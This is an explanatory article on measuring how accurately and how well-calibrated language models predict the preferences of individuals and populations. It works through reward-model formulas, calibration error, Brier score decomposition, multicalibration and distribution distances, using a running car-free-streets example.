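# Evaluating how well language models predict the preferences of different people: accuracy and calibration

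## What is being predicted, and for whom?

Researchers and companies ask language models to predict which of several answers a particular person would prefer, or how a population's preferences would divide among them. Developers use these predictions to train and grade chatbots and adapt them to their users, and some researchers use the predictions in place of survey responses. Because people often disagree about what makes a good answer, evaluators have to specify whose preferences are being predicted and compare the predictions with choices those people actually made.

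*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets as an illustration. Suppose a hundred residents each read the same two chatbot replies to this question, one arguing for expansion and one for keeping current access for cars, and 62 prefer the first while 38 prefer the second. Each resident is a rater, a person whose judgement is recorded, and the 62–38 split is the group's preference distribution.

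A model could predict which reply a particular resident chose, or it could estimate what share of residents chose each reply. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes a research competition that set these as separate tasks. In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the other person answers "hi". Four raters rated how sarcastic that answer was on a scale from 1 to 6, giving scores of 1, 3, 1 and 2. In Task A, models had to predict the distribution of scores, which for this item is half on 1 and a quarter each on 2 and 3. In Task B, they were given a rater's ID and had to predict that rater's score.

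The remaining target is a person's judgements over successive turns of a conversation. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains such sequences of judgements from 1,500 people. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant wrote an opening message and rated replies from up to four chatbots. The highest-rated chatbot continued the conversation, and the participant rated two more of its replies at every later turn. Earlier ratings therefore affect which replies a person judges later, and the dataset does not show how the other chatbots would have answered the second message.

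### From one person to a population

The basic quantity is P(answer | question, person), the probability that a particular person gives a particular answer to a question. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, write it with y for the answer, x for the question and r for the rater. A person mostly has one answer at a time, so the probability largely reflects the model's uncertainty about that person, though some of it reflects the person's own wavering. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to both rate and rank four chatbots after the same conversations, the highest-rated chatbot was also ranked first in only 68.8% of cases.

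Averaging over N people gives the distribution for the population:

P(y | x) = (1/N) × Σ P(y | x, r), summed over all N people.

If a model gives half the residents a 0.90 chance of preferring the expansion reply and the other half a 0.34 chance, it predicts that 62% of residents will prefer it. The reference population is the people whose recorded judgements determine whether that prediction is correct. The predicted share can also be calculated by averaging predictions for groups, weighted by group size, as long as the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone.

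A model can predict the overall shares correctly and still be wrong about many individuals. If it assigns the expansion reply to 62 residents and the other reply to 38, the shares are exactly right, but it can be wrong about as many as 76 of the hundred people if it picked the wrong 38. A model that always guesses "expansion" is right about 62 people but predicts that the whole city agrees. Even correct predictions for all hundred would reveal little about the city if the researchers had recruited them at a cycling club. Wu and Bodhwani add a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two groups still correctly predicts 50% overall.

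Kirk and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them. They then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each person's profile and the same transcripts, and asked it to predict that person's ranking. The chatbots' overall popularity in the simulated rankings correlated at 0.99 with their popularity in the human rankings. This is weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.99 would usually be, because it rests on only four chatbots and GPT-4o swapped the top two. For individuals, GPT-4o identified the favourite in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Because the aggregate result doesn't show how often individual predictions fail, claims about individual accuracy and population calibration (agreement between predicted and observed shares) need separate evidence.

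### What a model knows about the person

A model with no information about a person can do no better than predict the population's split of answers for everyone. Demographic facts such as age, country or party let it shift the prediction towards a group's answers, but people within a group also disagree, and a model that ignores this treats them as identical. Past judgements are more direct evidence. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a recorded choice is evidence of what a person prefers, not just a descriptor of who they are. A researcher can also condense past judgements into a value profile, a short text describing the person's values.

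The conversation so far is another source of evidence about a person. A resident might already have mentioned using a wheelchair or running a delivery business, details that a demographic form may not record. This evidence grows with each turn and is relevant to the topic being discussed, but it also depends on what the chatbot happened to say.

All these records are limited because people can choose only among the replies they see. If nobody offers the residents a compromise on car-free streets, none of them can choose it, however varied the residents are.

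### Who uses the predictions

Personalised assistants depend on predictions about individuals. Deployed ones mostly add a user's own instructions, or a summary of earlier chats, to the model's prompt. Kirk and colleagues also tested an alternative that learns a small set of numbers for each user from that user's ratings.

A simulated survey must accurately predict the share of people who give each answer, usually within subgroups as well. Companies now sell such surveys. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a system that the firm Semilattice built for a customer who wanted to survey small merchants that take card payments in person. Simulated users are language models instructed to converse or judge as a particular person would, and developers use them to test chatbots without recruiting anyone. Simulating users is harder than simulating a survey because the models have to produce plausible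 messages as well as plausible judgments.

Developers also use language models as judges, which read competing replies and pick the better one in place of a human rater. A judge that has no information about the rater gives the same verdict whoever the rater is. A reward model, the scoring system used in much chatbot training, does the same.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model takes a question and a reply and returns a single score, and training then pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores. To fit the scores, developers show raters pairs of replies and record which one each rater prefers. They usually assume that the Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

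P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

r(y) is the score of reply y (r no longer stands for a rater). If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a reply that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log P over all comparisons.

For the two replies about car-free streets, a lead of 0.49 reproduces the 62–38 split. A single score per reply can therefore represent how raters split over one pair, but not which raters preferred which reply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model.

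A third reply makes the problem worse. Suppose the chatbot also offers a compromise, expansion with exemptions. Fifty residents now rank full expansion first, thirty rank the compromise first, and twenty rank current access first. Those who favor full expansion or current access all rank the compromise second. Of the thirty who favor the compromise, twelve rank full expansion second and eighteen rank current access second. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.03 for the compromise, 0.77 for full expansion and 0 for current access.

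| Comparison | Residents who prefer the first reply | Share that the fitted scores imply |
|---|---|---|
| Full expansion or current access | 62% | 68% |
| Compromise or current access | 80% | 74% |
| Compromise or full expansion | 50% | 56% |

Every share is off by about six points. The formula requires the score gaps to add up, but the residents' preferences do not fit that rule. The compromise also ranks highest, although only thirty people put it first and it ties with full expansion head to head.

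Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why. When the formula fits the data as well as it can, the average chance it gives a reply of beating its rivals equals the average share of raters who preferred that reply to them. A reply with a higher average share therefore always gets a higher score. In the example the averages are 65%, 56% and 29%. The result assumes unlimited data and a model free to give each reply any score. Ranking replies by their average share is known as the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. It ranks broadly acceptable replies highly. A developer may want that, but it is a choice about how to settle disagreement, and critics of Borda object that it favours bland replies over distinctive ones.

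Many developers replace the raters' votes with the majority's choice before fitting a model, so a 62–38 split looks the same as a 98–2 split. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favoured one reply about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed.

Training the model to raise this score then widens the gap. In the idealised optimum, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. If the two original replies start out equally likely, the lead of 0.49 gives the expansion reply a 62% chance at β = 1, 92% at β = 5 and 99% at β = 10.

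Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need the information.

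### Three kinds of pluralism

If one ranking is not enough, we still have to decide what a model should do with the disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims, which the car-free streets example can illustrate.

Overton pluralism, named after the range of political ideas that a public finds acceptable, means presenting all the reasonable positions, whatever their popularity. Here those are full expansion, the compromise and current access. Steerable pluralism means following a chosen view faithfully. If the model is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it answers consistently from that priority. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a stated population does. Over a hundred runs, the model would argue for the three positions about 50, 30 and 20 times.

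If a model is meant to present all reasonable views, someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a careless list creates false balance. Steering a model by a broad label such as nationality can lead it to stereotype people. Matching a population's distribution of opinions reproduces harmful opinions as often as they occur there. It also requires choosing a population, and the right choice is not obvious for a chatbot with users everywhere.

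Researchers disagree about how to classify personalisation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism, with a single user's values as the chosen view. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem. The disagreement is partly about labels, but separating the two is useful because it keeps readers from taking a good result with individual users as evidence that a population is represented.

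### Origins

One of the work's two main roots is the study of disagreement among people who label data for machine learning. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates a single true label and treats departures from it as raters' errors. That makes more sense for a medical record than for a judgement of offensiveness. *Jury Learning* (2022) cites a toxicity dataset in which, on average, more than a third of raters disagreed with a "toxic" label, even after a correction for noise.

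In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) gave each rater a separate output on top of a shared language model, so the model learned eighteen people's views of hate speech instead of a single label. Across seven tasks on hate speech and emotion, this matched or beat training on majority labels. They still measured accuracy against the majority label, but the spread among the raters' predicted labels also tracked real disagreement better than the usual measures of model uncertainty.

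The other root is political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) coined the term "silicon samples" for simulated respondents built from real people's backgrounds. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a large survey, they wrote a short first-person text giving the person's race, age, ideology, party and other details. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, then completed a sentence about how that person had voted. The people whose writing trained GPT-3 are not a fair sample of Americans, so the researchers used the formula above to average its predictions over the backgrounds in the survey.

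GPT-3 estimated the Republican share of the two-party vote in 2012 at 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the survey's participants. Its estimate for 2016 was 43.2%, compared with 47.7% among participants, and for 2020 it was 47.2%, compared with 41.2%. Argyle and colleagues cautioned that such results do not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual, but they also compared individual votes and found agreement of 85% to 89%. Much of that agreement probably came from giving the model each person's party and ideology. Agreement reached 97% among strong partisans but was only 53% to 62% among independents who leaned to neither party, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

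## What does calibration mean when people disagree?

Counting the votes a model predicts correctly treats a prediction made at 55% the same as one made at 99%. Calibration tests the probabilities themselves. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Similarly, predictions about preferences have probability calibration if a fraction p of the predictions given probability p come true.

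When raters disagree, a prediction can "come true" in several senses. It can match the answer a particular person chose, or the answer most people chose. A predicted share comes true if that share of people chose the answer. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Suppose a hundred people choose between answers A and B, and 60 of them prefer A. They belong to two groups of 50. In group 1, 45 people (90%) prefer A, and in group 2 only 15 (30%) do. Four predictors estimate the probability that each person prefers A:

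- Predictor 1 gives everyone 0.6.
- Predictor 2 gives members of group 1 0.9 and members of group 2 0.3.
- Predictor 3 gives everyone 1.0.
- Predictor 4 has the groups the wrong way round, with 0.3 for group 1 and 0.9 for group 2.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check calibration, an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Each bin's average predicted probability that a person prefers A is then compared with the fraction of people in the bin who do. A reliability diagram plots that fraction against the average prediction, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Predictor 2 has two points on the diagonal, at 0.3 and 0.9. Predictor 4's two points are far from it, because 90% of the people it assigns a probability of 0.3 prefer A, and 30% of those it assigns 0.9 do.

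The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average prediction in bin b − fraction that came true in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. With a separate bin for each predicted value, the four predictors have ECEs of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.6.

Confidence calibration, a version that Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017, checks only the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. When there are more than two answers, a model can pass this check even if its probabilities for the others are wrong. In the car-free streets example, 50% of residents put full expansion first, 30% the compromise and 20% current access. A model that predicts 50%, 10% and 40% passes because its top answer has the right probability, but it predicts a third of the actual support for the compromise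 and twice the actual support for current access.

### Why one choice cannot test a probability

Suppose Maria belongs to group 1 and picks B. Predictor 2 gave her a 0.9 chance of preferring A. If predictor 2 is calibrated, about one in ten people with that prediction will pick B, so her choice is only weak evidence against it. A single choice can refute a prediction only if the predicted probability was exactly 0 or 1.

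There is also no record of Maria's true probability to compare with the prediction. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines the true probability as the chance of the outcome given all the information available to the algorithm. By that definition, Maria's true probability is 0.6 if the model has no information about her and 0.9 if it is given her group.

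Every test of calibration therefore pools cases, and the pool has to be fairly large. If 50 people each have a 90% chance of preferring A and choose independently, between 41 and 49 of them will prefer A about 97% of the time. An observed share from 82% to 98% is therefore compatible with a correct prediction of 0.9.

The choice of pool also changes what the test can detect. Suppose the two groups were instead two questions, each with 50 answers, and that 90% of people prefer A on one question and 30% on the other. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 for every answer has an ECE of zero over the pool of 100 answers, but it misses the split on each question by 30 percentage points. An evaluator therefore has to pool people within a question to test whether the model predicts the split on it, and pool many of Maria's choices to test whether the model's confidence about her is justified.

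Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, found a similar discrepancy in next-word prediction. They used a dataset in which about 40 people had guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in English texts. When only the word in the original text counted as correct, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had an ECE of 0.02, so its confidence in its top word was about right on average. Predictions built from half of the human guesses had a worse ECE, 0.11. But those predictions were much closer than GPT-2's to the spread of human guesses at each point. On average, 64% of GPT-2's probability would have had to move to match the human guesses, compared with 42% for one half of the human guesses to match the other.

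### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of A and y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise. For Predictor 1, the 60 people who prefer A each contribute (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and the other 40 each contribute 0.6² = 0.36. The average is 0.24.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score has three parts:

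Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The derivation is short. Take the n_k people who received the same prediction P_k, and call the share of them who chose A o_k. Their average squared error is

(P_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k).

The first term is the gap between the prediction and the observed share. The second is the error that remains even if the two are equal, because individuals choose A or B and never 90% of A. Averaged over everyone, this second term equals ō(1 − ō) − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)², where ō is the overall share who chose A. That gives the three parts:

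- Reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(P_k − o_k)². It measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)². It measures how well the predictions separate people who are likely to choose A from people who are not.
- Uncertainty = ō(1 − ō). It depends only on the people, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every predictor.

In the table, accuracy counts any prediction above 0.5 as a guess of A.

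| Predictor | Group 1 | Group 2 | Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 60% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 60% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 60% |

Predictor 2 has a resolution of 0.09 because each group's share is 0.3 away from the overall share of 0.6, and 0.3² = 0.09. Its score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. Predictor 4 separates the same groups, so its resolution is also 0.09, but its predictions are off by 0.6 for both groups. Since 0.6² = 0.36, its score is 0.36 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.51.

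Predictor 1 is perfectly calibrated but contains no information about individuals. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, calls a forecaster with zero resolution "uninformed". Predictor 3 is equally uninformed and has the same accuracy, because both favor A every time. The 0.16 difference between their Brier scores comes entirely from Predictor 3's false certainty.

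Siegert also describes reliability in a more practical way, as the amount by which the Brier score improves when each prediction is replaced with the share of people who chose A among those who received that prediction. This correction turns Predictor 3 into Predictor 1, lowering the score from 0.40 to 0.24, and Predictor 4 into Predictor 2, lowering it from 0.51 to 0.15. Predictor 4, the worst of the four, therefore separates the groups as well as Predictor 2, the best, and anyone with enough recorded choices could correct it. The correction does not change Predictor 1, which would need new information about people to improve.

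These sums are exact only when the evaluator groups people by the precise probability they received. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that bins that mix different predictions require two more terms, for how much the predictions vary within a bin and how they vary together with the outcomes there. In their example with 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, omitting these terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins.

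In the extreme case, all hundred people are in one bin. Predictor 4's average prediction and the observed share are both 0.6, so its ECE is zero. The usual three parts of the Brier score then add up to 0.24, less than half of the predictor's actual score of 0.51.

### From population calibration to multicalibration

That single-bin comparison tests population calibration because it compares only the predicted and observed shares. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the correct share for two competing responses as the probability that a random annotator from the population prefers one to the other.

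If a model's predictions for one question are calibrated over the whole population, its predicted share is also right, because an average error of zero at every level of prediction means an average error of zero overall. The reverse is not true. Predictor 4, for example, matches the population share exactly but is wrong about 80 people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call the weaker property, getting the share right, accuracy in expectation. They give the example of a population in which everyone has an even chance of some outcome. A predictor that assigns 1 to half of these people and 0 to the other half has the right average, but its predictions differ between people who are identical.

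Ordinary calibration rules that out, but it still permits Predictor 1, which ignores a real difference. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, requires calibration within every group on a list as well as overall. Among the people in each group who received prediction v, the average of their true probabilities must be within a chosen tolerance α of v. The definition exempts a small fraction of each group because some predictions may apply to too few people to test.

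Predictor 1 fails this test because it gives group 1 a probability of 0.6 when the share who prefer A is 0.9. Predictor 2 passes for both groups. But the groups on the list may overlap, which makes the test harder to pass. Suppose the list also includes people over sixty. Twenty of them belong to group 2, and only two of those twenty prefer A. Predictor 2 gives these twenty people a probability of 0.3 when the share is 0.1, so it is not multicalibrated for the longer list.

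Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe an algorithm that produces such predictions. In its simplest form, it starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone, then looks for a group whose average prediction is too far from the observed share. It shifts that group's predictions to close the gap, then looks again. In the example, it checks all hundred people and moves their predictions to 0.6. It then checks group 1 and raises its predictions to 0.9, and checks group 2 and lowers its predictions to 0.3, which reproduces Predictor 2. The full algorithm makes separate corrections for people in the same group whose predictions differ.

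They prove that the procedure stops after a limited number of corrections and that multicalibration is possible with little loss of accuracy. For any set of existing predictors, there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities is less than 6α above that of the best in the set. The amount of data required is a more serious problem. Their bound on the number of recorded outcomes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises about 45-fold when the tolerance is halved and nearly threefold when the size of the smallest group is halved. If the list included every possible group, multicalibration would require essentially perfect predictions about individuals, which can't be learned from a small sample.

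Even Predictor 2 gives the 15 people in group 2 who prefer A a low probability of preferring it. Some algorithmic fairness researchers would object, because they want people with the same outcome to receive the same average prediction regardless of group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reply that such a rule can conflict with correct probabilities. In the example, nothing in the data distinguishes those 15 people from the other 35 members of group 2 before they choose. The reply depends on the data available, however, because a predictor that also had their past choices might be able to tell them apart.

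The guarantee also covers only the groups on the list. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) applies multicalibration to judgements of toxicity, safety and preference, and builds the groups in three ways: by clustering the reasons raters gave, by assigning judgements to categories of values defined by experts, or by using the raters' demographics. The first two methods group judgements instead of people, so Maria's answers to different questions can fall into different groups.

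Grouping people by their reasons avoids assuming that people of the same age or country think alike. But Parappan and Henao test it using the rater's reason for the same judgement that the model is predicting. A real system would not usually have that reason until the person had chosen, so those results are weaker evidence about predicting new choices.

Matching shares also applies to a set of reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of models that score one response above another equals the share of people who prefer that response.

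### When the majority counts as the right answer

Machine learning researchers often check predictions against a single label for each item, usually the answer most raters chose. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this penalises a model for reporting real disagreement. If a model gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it, its most probable answer is always the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%. Its confidence equals the size of the majority, which is below 100% whenever people disagree. Expected calibration error (ECE) treats this difference as an error, which the model could remove only by giving the majority's answer 100% confidence, as if everyone agreed.

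In the four-predictor example, if the majority's answer, A, counts as correct for all hundred people, Predictor 1 has an ECE of 0.4 and Predictor 3 has an ECE of zero. If each person's own choice counts as correct, Predictor 1 has an ECE of zero and Predictor 3 has an ECE of 0.4.

Baan and colleagues tested the argument on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and "The woman is sewing", the votes split 35, 34 and 31. Predictions equal to the exact vote shares always favored the majority answer but gave it a probability of only about 75% on average, so their ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had a better ECE of 0.14, although its top answer matched the majority only 74% of the time. ChaosNLI consists of sentence pairs on which earlier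 raters were divided, so the ECE of exact vote shares would be lower on a typical dataset.

Baan and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, a common fix that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the predictions less extreme. This cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that closely matched the votes. They chose the constant using the test data itself, so these results were close to the best the method could achieve.

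They propose comparing predicted and observed shares item by item instead. This requires many raters per item, and they acknowledge that pooling the votes may hide different subpopulations. The 60–40 split in the example combines one group at 90% and another at 30%.

The title of their paper goes further than the argument requires. The main problem is treating the majority's answer as the right one, and an evaluator can avoid this and still use ECE by scoring each prediction against a randomly chosen person's answer. A model that reports the exact share of people who give each answer then has an expected calibration gap of zero. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculated both versions of ECE on artificial data. Raters agreed completely about two clusters of cases and split 70–30 over a third cluster. Temperature scaling fitted to the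 majority labels reduced ECE against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised ECE against a random rater from 6.26% to 9.64%.

Tao and colleagues also found that evaluators do not always need many votes per item. On all four of their benchmarks, temperature scaling worked as well with one randomly drawn label per item as with the full vote shares. A large pool of single labels is enough to set the temperature, which is one constant, but not to check the predicted split on any particular item.

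Treating each choice as the outcome makes sense for preferences, because the choice is what the model is supposed to predict. But when doctors disagree about a medical scan, some of the disagreement is error, because the patient either has the disease or does not. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) analyses this case. Suppose doctors wrongly mark 10% of healthy patients as ill and miss 20% of ill ones. If a model gives each patient in a group a 90% chance of being ill, and 90% of them are, a doctor will mark only 73% as ill, so the calibrated model looks overconfident. Adding more patients does not remove this bias, and in general, averaging the doctors' labels or taking their majority vote does not remove it either.

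A reported ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states what counted as correct. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, name the target for every ECE they report. They had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech and, in half of the task designs, state how confident they were. They then compared the stated confidence with four kinds of agreement:

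- with the same model's label on another run
- with its label under a different task design
- with one human's label
- with the majority of human labels

A model's stated confidence predicted whether it would repeat its own label better than it predicted whether a person would agree with that label. Asking the models for their confidence also raised the share of tweets they marked as offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

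### Two other uses of the word

Researchers on recommender systems call a list of recommendations "calibrated" when its mix of items matches a user's past interests. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, trace this use to a 2018 paper by Harald Steck. In Steck's example, a user has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, so about 70% of the recommended films should be romances. Systems usually do this by reordering another algorithm's list, giving up some predicted relevance for a better match.

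This comparison is between two mixes of genres for one user and does not test a predicted probability. A list with the right mix could consist entirely of films the user would dislike. The comparison also assumes that past behaviour is the right target, although interests change and some past choices matter more than others.

Developers of simulated users give "calibration" another meaning. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) use "outcome calibration" for agreement between an AI agent's outcomes with simulated users and its outcomes with real ones, including how often it completes the task and how it fails. They state that they do not mean the calibration of predicted probabilities.

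Matching success rates, like matching population shares, doesn't guarantee that individual cases match. An agent might complete 60% of tasks with real users and 60% with simulated ones, but not the same tasks. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore also pair each simulated conversation with a real one and check whether the two had the same outcome.

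## Which metrics are used, and what does each one miss?

Besides the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE), researchers report accuracy, rank correlations and several distances between distributions. Which model ranks best can depend on the metric. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) attributes such reversals to the metrics measuring different aspects of how people voted. An evaluator therefore has to decide which claim to test before choosing a metric.

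### Individual choices

Accuracy is the share of choices that a model predicts correctly. Using it to support claims about individuals requires records of who chose what. If a model cannot tell two people apart and they disagree about a pair of replies, no single guess is right about both people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) rejected accuracy partly because its data did not identify the raters.

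Log loss, unlike accuracy, takes confidence into account. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the answer the person actually chose. The loss for one answer is 0.11 when q is 0.9, 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 4.6 when q is 0.01. The four predictors in the previous section have log losses of 0.67, 0.47, infinity and 1.38. Predictor 3 gave A a probability of 1 for everyone, so a single person who prefers B makes its log loss infinite. The Brier score, by contrast, ranks it ahead of Predictor 4, which reversed the two groups' preferences. Evaluators can avoid infinite scores by capping the probabilities, but the result then depends on the cap. Predictor 3 scores 1.85 with a cap of 0.99 and 2.76 with a cap of 0.999.

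If people rank several replies, Kendall's tau compares the predicted order with theirs, one pair of replies at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the number of pairs they order the same way, subtracting the number they order differently, and dividing by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0. Four chatbots make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The penalty is the same at the top of the ranking as at the bottom, although only a swap at the top changes the winner. Short rankings can also score well by chance. A random ranking of four chatbots scores at least 0.67 one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders do.

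Halpern and colleagues used tau to compare reward models with each other. A low value suggested that the models had learned different preferences, but random noise in the models would also lower it, so tau alone cannot show that the differences between models match differences between real people.

On a rating scale, accuracy treats a guess of 5 as no better than a guess of 1 when the rater said 6. The average absolute difference between guess and rating gives credit for being close, but it changes which guess is best. If a model gives a rater a 40% chance of answering 1, a 25% chance of answering 2 and a 35% chance of answering 3, the best guess for accuracy is 1, the most probable answer. The best guess for absolute difference is 2, the median, which is off by 0.75 on average, compared with 0.95 for a guess of 1. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes a system that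 submits the most probable answer or the median depending on how the organisers score the dataset.

### Distances between distributions

Let P(y) be the observed share of people who gave answer y, and Q(y) the share the model predicted. Four distances are common:

- Total variation: TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|
- Kullback–Leibler divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))
- Jensen–Shannon divergence: JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q
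- Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance: the smallest total of share moved × distance moved that turns Q into P

Total variation is the easiest to interpret, because it is the share of probability that would have to move for the prediction to match people's answers. Some papers report the Manhattan distance, which leaves out the ½ and is therefore twice as large. KL divergence is the extra log loss from predicting Q when people's answers follow P.

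In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group's answers to a question split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, even though the model gives zero probability to an answer that one person in ten chose. The table compares that prediction with two others that have the same total variation distance from the group's answers. The last column assumes that the answers are ordered, such as "agree", "neutral" and "disagree".

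| Predicted shares | TV | KL(P‖Q) | JS | Earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.1 | infinite | 0.040 | 0.1 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.1 | infinite | 0.036 | 0.2 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.1 |

KL divergence reveals the missing view in only one direction. For the first prediction, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, but KL(Q‖P) is only 0.12. An infinite value can also result from sampling error. If an evaluator estimates a model's shares from 20 sampled answers, an answer that the model gives 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of not appearing.

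JS divergence is always finite, and it scores the first prediction almost six times worse than the third. Its units are harder to interpret, and papers differ in how they report it. The 0.040 in the table becomes 0.057 with base-2 logarithms, and some researchers take the square root, which gives 0.20 or 0.24 depending on the base. Because no single distance captures every kind of error, Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting a distance alongside a separate check for missing answers.

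The order of the answers matters when some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. The first prediction moves the missing tenth from "disagree" to "neutral", and the second moves it all the way to "agree", which doubles the earth mover's distance. Answers such as three chatbots or three religions have no natural order, so the distance would depend on the order in which they are listed. With only two answers, as *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) points out, the earth mover's and Manhattan distances are equivalent, apart from that factor of two.

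To calculate the earth mover's distance on an ordered scale, an evaluator can split the scale between each pair of neighbouring answers and add up the errors in the predicted share of answers above each split. This assumes that all steps are equally large, though people may find it easier to move from "agree" to "neutral" than from "neutral" to "disagree". Longer scales also have a larger maximum distance (5 on a scale from 1 to 6, and 10 on a scale from −5 to 5), so scores from datasets with different scales are not comparable.

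Some researchers compare only the amount of disagreement, using entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) reports the gap in entropy alongside several distances. Reporting both is sensible, because a model that predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the group above has exactly the right entropy but puts 60% of its probability on the wrong answers.

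A model that always predicts about 0.5 can also do well on distance metrics when yes/no questions divide people almost evenly, because its predictions will be close to the observed shares. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* therefore also measures whether a model can rank divisive items above items on which people agree, which a constant prediction cannot do.

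### The noise floor

All these distances compare a model with observed shares, which are themselves estimates. Suppose a fraction p of a population prefers A, and n randomly chosen raters judge the item. The share s of them who choose A averages p, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the model predicts q, its squared error against the observed share is

(q − s)² = (q − p)² − 2(q − p)(s − p) + (s − p)².

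The middle term averages zero, because s is equally likely to err in ways that help and hurt the model. The expected score is therefore

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

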